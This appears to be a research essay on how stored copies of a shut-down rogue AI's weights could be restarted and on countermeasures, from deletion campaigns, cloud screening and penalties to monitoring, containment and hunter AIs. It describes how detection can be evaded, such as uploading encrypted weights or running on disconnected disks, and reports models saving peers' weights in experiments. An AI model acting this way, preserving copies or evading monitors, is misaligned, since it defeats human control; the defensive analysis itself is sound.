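All of this applies when no copy of the rogue AI is running. Running copies can restart stored ones themselves if they know where the disks are and have a reason to use them. If *n* copies are running and each restarts stored copies at a rate *s*, the total restart rate is *Np* + *ns*.

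Suppose 50 copies are still running. Each makes 0.8 copies a month by transferring its weights to a new machine, restarts another 0.1 a month from disks, and has a removal rate of 1 a month. The holders are the same 10,000 as before.

| | Nobody willing to restart a copy | 10,000 holders, 0.1 restarts a year |
|---|---|---|
| **No copies running** | No restarts, except by a trigger or by accident | 0.1 restarts a year |
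| **50 copies running** | 5 restarts a month at first, none after the last copy stops | 5 restarts a month at first, 0.1 a year after the last copy stops |

While the 50 copies are running, they cause 600 times as many restarts as the holders do. Without the disks, the population would have an even chance of dying out within about 14 months, after some 250 copies in total; with them, those figures rise to about 21 months and 500 copies. Stored copies can also turn a shrinking population into a growing one. If each running copy restarted 0.3 copies a month from disks instead of 0.1, new copies would appear faster than defenders removed them, and the population would have a better than 99% chance of lasting.

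The term *ns* falls to zero when *n* does. It would not rise again immediately after a person restarted a copy, because an agent started from the weights alone would not know where the other disks were. The argument that stored copies matter little is therefore strongest when no copies are running and nobody is willing to restart one. Only triggers and accidents could then restart a copy, and both become less likely as people replace old machines.

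Running copies and willing people are more dangerous together than the sum of their separate dangers. A running AI can talk to people who hold stored copies, pay them and send them instructions, all of which raise *p*. One willing person can shelter the last running copy while defenders remove the others.

Other AI systems do not fit neatly into the table. An agent built on a different model might save or start a rogue AI's weights, though the evidence so far is only about saving them. Shutting down the rogue AI would not shut down that agent. Any such system belongs with the holders in the right-hand column. The number of AI agents at work is growing much faster than the number of people.

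## Deleting copies or preventing their use

After a shutdown, defenders can try to reduce the number of stored copies or make it less likely that anyone starts one. Holders differ greatly in how likely they are to restart a copy, and those who delete a file when a government asks are mostly people who would never have run it, so deletion requests reduce the expected restarts by less than they reduce the number of copies. If every holder were equally likely to restart a copy, halving the number of copies would halve the expected restarts, as would halving the chance that each copy is started.

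Preventing use can work even if every copy still exists. The Spiral Personas, for example, faded although users had kept their spores. To stop someone with a private copy of a rogue AI's weights from running it, defenders would have to control something other than the model, such as hardware, a network connection or the holder's risk of getting caught.

### Who deletes a copy when asked

Suppose 10,000 people hold copies. Ten of them are determined, and each has a 10% chance of restarting a copy in a given year. The other 9,990 are indifferent, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. On average, the determined holders would restart 1 copy a year and the indifferent ones about 0.1, so the ten determined holders account for about 91% of expected restarts.

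A government now asks everyone to delete the file, and 9,000 indifferent people do. This removes 90% of the copies but lowers the expected number of restarts by only 8%.

| What happens | Copies left | Expected restarts a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1.10 | 68% |
| 9,000 indifferent holders delete | 1,000 | 1.01 | 65% |
| All 9,990 indifferent holders delete | 10 | 1.00 | 65% |
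| 9,000 holders picked at random delete | 1,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Police seize the copies of five determined holders | 9,995 | 0.60 | 47% |

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a copy of a rogue AI, and ten of them are determined to restart it. Deleting 90% of the copies at random would, on average, remove those held by nine of the ten. But a voluntary campaign isn't random, because the determined holders are less likely to take part. Seizing the copies of five determined holders would do more to prevent a restart than persuading all 9,990 other people to delete theirs, though police would first have to identify the determined holders.

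Officials could easily overrate a deletion campaign, because they can count the people who report deleting a file but can't tell which of them might have restarted the AI. They can also do little to check the reports, since a holder can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another at a friend's house.

### When deletion is worth more

The example assumes that indifferent holders stay indifferent. If somebody published a free program that ran the AI with one click, each indifferent holder's chance of a restart might rise to 1 in 1,000 a year. There would be about 11 restarts a year if all 10,000 holders still had their copies, but about 2 after the deletion campaign. Deletion also doesn't depend on continued enforcement, as penalties and checks do.

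Indifferent holders can also supply people who, like GPT-4o's supporters, want a copy but have none. Suppose such a person could ask every indifferent holder, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of handing over the file. With 9,990 holders, the person would almost certainly get a copy. The chance would be 63% with 990 holders and about 10% with 100. Deletion therefore does little to cut off the supply until nearly all the copies are gone.

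### Removing files from public repositories

If a site like Hugging Face removed a rogue AI's weights, they would be harder to get for hobbyists who first heard of the AI after the shutdown and for a surviving agent that planned to download a fresh copy. People who had already downloaded the file would still have it, whether or not they knew what it was.

The closest legal precedent is Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which bans AI models made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. A company that stores such a model for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or blocks access once it finds out. A similar rule for rogue AI weights would give repositories a strong reason to act on a warning, but little reason to look for renamed copies themselves, which they could do by comparing uploads with a published fingerprint.

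People also move files to places that ignore such rules. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an anonymous webpage with links to models of the banned kind. Removing the weights would do little good if the AI's behaviour came from a prompt given to an ordinary open-weight model.

### Checks by computing providers

Most people who wanted to restart a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to rent graphics cards. A provider that checked its customers and what they ran could stop fans who had pooled their money, or a criminal without access to hacked machines.

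US rules and proposals on cloud computing mostly address a different problem, which is foreign rivals getting access to American chips:

- The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers. It was still only a proposal in March 2025.
- A January bill in the US House of Representatives (2026) would make cloud companies find out whether specified foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models.
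- A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The agency that issued it, BIS (2026), wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around its limits on shipping chips.

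None of these would stop an American from renting 32 cards in Virginia to run a stored copy. The tests concern where customers are based or whether they are training a model, and a restart involves only inference.

The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to renew his call on 8 December for a broader measure, a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour. The proposal is also part of an effort against US rivals, but it could lead cloud companies to report a restarted agent that began attacking other computers.

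Identity checks would not stop a fan of the AI who has a clean record and a valid credit card. To catch that person, a provider would have to examine the weights customers load, which many customers with valuable models of their own would resist. A customer could also evade a disk scan by uploading the file in encrypted form and decrypting it only in memory.

Checks on computer rentals would not affect someone who ran a small model on their own graphics card, or a worm that ran on hijacked computers.

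In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence, which could restrict even people who own their hardware. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also reports that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge ones included the technology. Chips sold earlier would keep working, and gaming cards would probably be exempt. The licence would also have to depend on what the chip was running, because otherwise someone with a stored copy and a licensed chip could run the rogue AI on it.

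### Penalties for having or running a listed model

A government could publish a list of dangerous models and punish anyone who ran or possessed one. The British law bans possession, with a maximum sentence of five years, but it had not come into force by July 2026. It covers "information in electronic form", so a similar law for rogue AI would cover a file of weights even if nobody had ever run it.

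The law gives a defence to a person who did not know what they had and had no cause to suspect it, and to a person who received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The defendant has to prove the defence in either case. These defences would protect someone with a renamed rogue AI on a laptop, and the second gives anyone who finds out what they have been sent a reason to delete it quickly.

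A ban on possession would mostly work on people who would also delete their copies if asked. Indifferent holders would comply, and so would many hobbyists, who have little to gain from keeping the file. People convinced the shutdown was unjust might hide their copies more carefully.

Criminals are more likely to respond to a penalty for running the rogue AI, because it makes the rogue AI less attractive relative to a free model, whose earnings stay the same. In the earlier profit calculation, if the monthly chance of getting caught with the stored copy rose from 5% to 10%, the revenue the copy needs to beat the free model would rise from $190,000 to $240,000. A longer sentence would have the same effect if it doubled what the criminal would pay to avoid punishment.

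*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill in the US Congress, proposes up to 20 years in prison for developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Restarting a stored copy would presumably count as deploying it. But the ban would cover only an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, so it might not cover one that was merely very good at hacking.

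Both kinds of penalty depend on finding the holder. Possession is easier to prove because police need only the disk, but they must have a reason to examine it. British border officers can already scan a device for known abuse images in about 15 seconds, according to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act lets them require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it holds such material. A similar scan could recognise an exact copy of a rogue AI's weights, and it is one of the few measures that could find a file on a disconnected disk. However, someone would have to carry the disk across a border and come under suspicion. The scan finds only files already in the database, so it could miss a compressed or retrained version.

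If the law banned running the model but not having a copy, thousands of harmless people with copies would not be breaking it. They might then be more willing to report them, or to say who had asked them for one.

### Supervised facilities

A ban on possession could still allow the guarded laboratory that investigators would need. Under the British law, ministers can permit approved organisations to possess the banned models for purposes such as testing the models' capabilities.

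A guarded archive could also collect copies that a deletion campaign would miss. Someone who thinks deleting an AI is like killing it will refuse to delete a copy, but might hand it over in return for a promise to preserve it. If three of the ten determined holders did this, the expected number of restarts would fall from 1.1 to 0.8 a year, over three times the reduction that 9,000 deletions would produce. The offer would work only on people who wanted the AI kept safe, not on those who wanted to talk to it or make money from it. Holders could also hand over a duplicate and keep the original.

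Proposals in the US Congress differ on whether to destroy or keep a dangerous AI. Sanders and Casar want a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligent AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House in July 2026, would instead require a company that receives an emergency shutdown order to preserve the weights and records of what the system did. Neither bill has become law.

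Lieu's bill would do little about copies held outside the big companies. It covers businesses that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power. It exempts anyone who operates such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, including most of the fans, researchers and hobbyists who might restart a copy.

### Monitoring for running copies

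Defenders can also leave the stored copies alone and concentrate on finding any that someone starts. This has a large advantage over deletion because defenders don't need to know who has the file or why.

In the earlier example of ten determined and 9,990 indifferent holders, suppose each running copy makes an average of 1.25 new ones before defenders remove it, so that one restart in five leads to a lasting return. The chance of a lasting return within ten years is then 89% before the deletion campaign and 87% after it. If better monitoring halved the average time a copy survived, each copy would make only about 0.63 new ones, and every outbreak would die out, whoever had started it.

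Monitoring strangers' computers is much harder than monitoring a company's own agents, and even companies miss a lot. Axios reports that in one test, Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause an agent that sets off an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but nobody could pause an agent on a private machine that way.

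Responsibility is also unclear once an agent runs on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under a single organisation from those on public infrastructure with no central authority. Controls on the second kind depend increasingly on shared rules and collective action. A restarted rogue AI would be an extreme case, because the person running it would probably be hiding. Cloud companies, banks and the victims of its attacks would each see part of what it did, and somebody would have to combine their evidence.

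Monitoring would miss a copy that only answers questions on an isolated computer, though that copy can do much less harm. Monitoring would also help little against an AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed it.

### Neutralization after a large shutdown

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a diagnostic "safe mode" after a loss of control, and keeping them there until defenders have verified that the threat is gone. He discusses this mainly in the context of accidents, but considers it prudent after any such incident and thinks AI data centres may benefit from a specialised safe mode. In an ordinary safe mode, a computer starts only the programs needed to examine it. A server set to resume a rogue agent after a power cut would therefore not resume it, and engineers could look for the agent and for any triggers that would restart it before returning the server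 to normal operation. This would help most against accidental restarts, but would not affect copies on disconnected disks.

Replacing the affected computers and networks would also remove the copies and triggers on them, provided that somebody destroyed the old equipment. If a recycling firm sold the old drives second-hand, the buyers would have the copies. Replacement would miss any copy on a spare disk in a drawer, because nobody would have listed the disk for replacement.

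Keeping containment in place would instead limit what a restarted copy can do. In Gruetzemacher's example, the power comes back but networks and consumer devices stay disconnected. A person with a good graphics card could still load the weights from a disk, but the agent could not use the internet to earn money or spread. Of the three options, only this one would restrict a determined holder with their own hardware. However, Gruetzemacher writes only that containment "may be able to persist" in this example, and someone could still carry a disk between machines.

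If defenders kept containment in place until they had dealt with every stored copy, they could never lift it, because nobody can verify that no copies remain anywhere in the world. A workable rule would be to remove the running copies and any triggers that defenders can find, then accept some risk from the stored copies. Gruetzemacher also recommends strengthening backup power and supplies of food and medicine so that shutdowns do less harm, which could give defenders more time to search before the pressure to reconnect became too great.

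### AI tools that hunt a rogue AI

Defenders could also send an AI to search for the copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers two such tools. Both are speculative and would spread by breaking into computers.

A "hunter/killer AI" would search each machine it entered for the rogue AI and remove it. It would need to be skilled at hacking and able to defeat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. Vermeer doubts that one system could do all of this, because the restrictions that keep it under control might make it too weak to win. One advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered devices for computing power.

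"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power with useless calculations, without looking for the rogue AI. Vermeer is unsure that they could compete with a powerful rogue AI, which might learn to eradicate them. An off switch would help people get rid of the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks these tools would be more useful for neutralization than for containment, because they can't immediately cut off the power and networks an AI depends on. Gruetzemacher also calls them hypothetical and expects an effective hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as its target.

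A hunter could delete stored weights from any connected disk it managed to reach, including disks whose owners did not know what was on them. Digital vermin would not affect a stored file, because the file uses no computing power, but they might slow down an agent that somebody later started on the same machine. Neither could reach a disconnected disk.

The hunter might also save the rogue AI's weights instead of deleting them, as some models did in the peer-preservation experiments. A hunter that spread by copying its own weights would leave a copy on every machine it had run on, and defenders would have to delete those copies too.

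Vermeer's other two options are more drastic, but they wouldn't reach the disconnected disk either. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. The last resort is to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse could take about 150 detonations, and warns that other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack. The pulse does most damage to devices attached to long cables. The damage also depends on whether a device is switched on, and buildings provide some shielding, so an unplugged disk in a drawer would be one of the devices most likely to survive.
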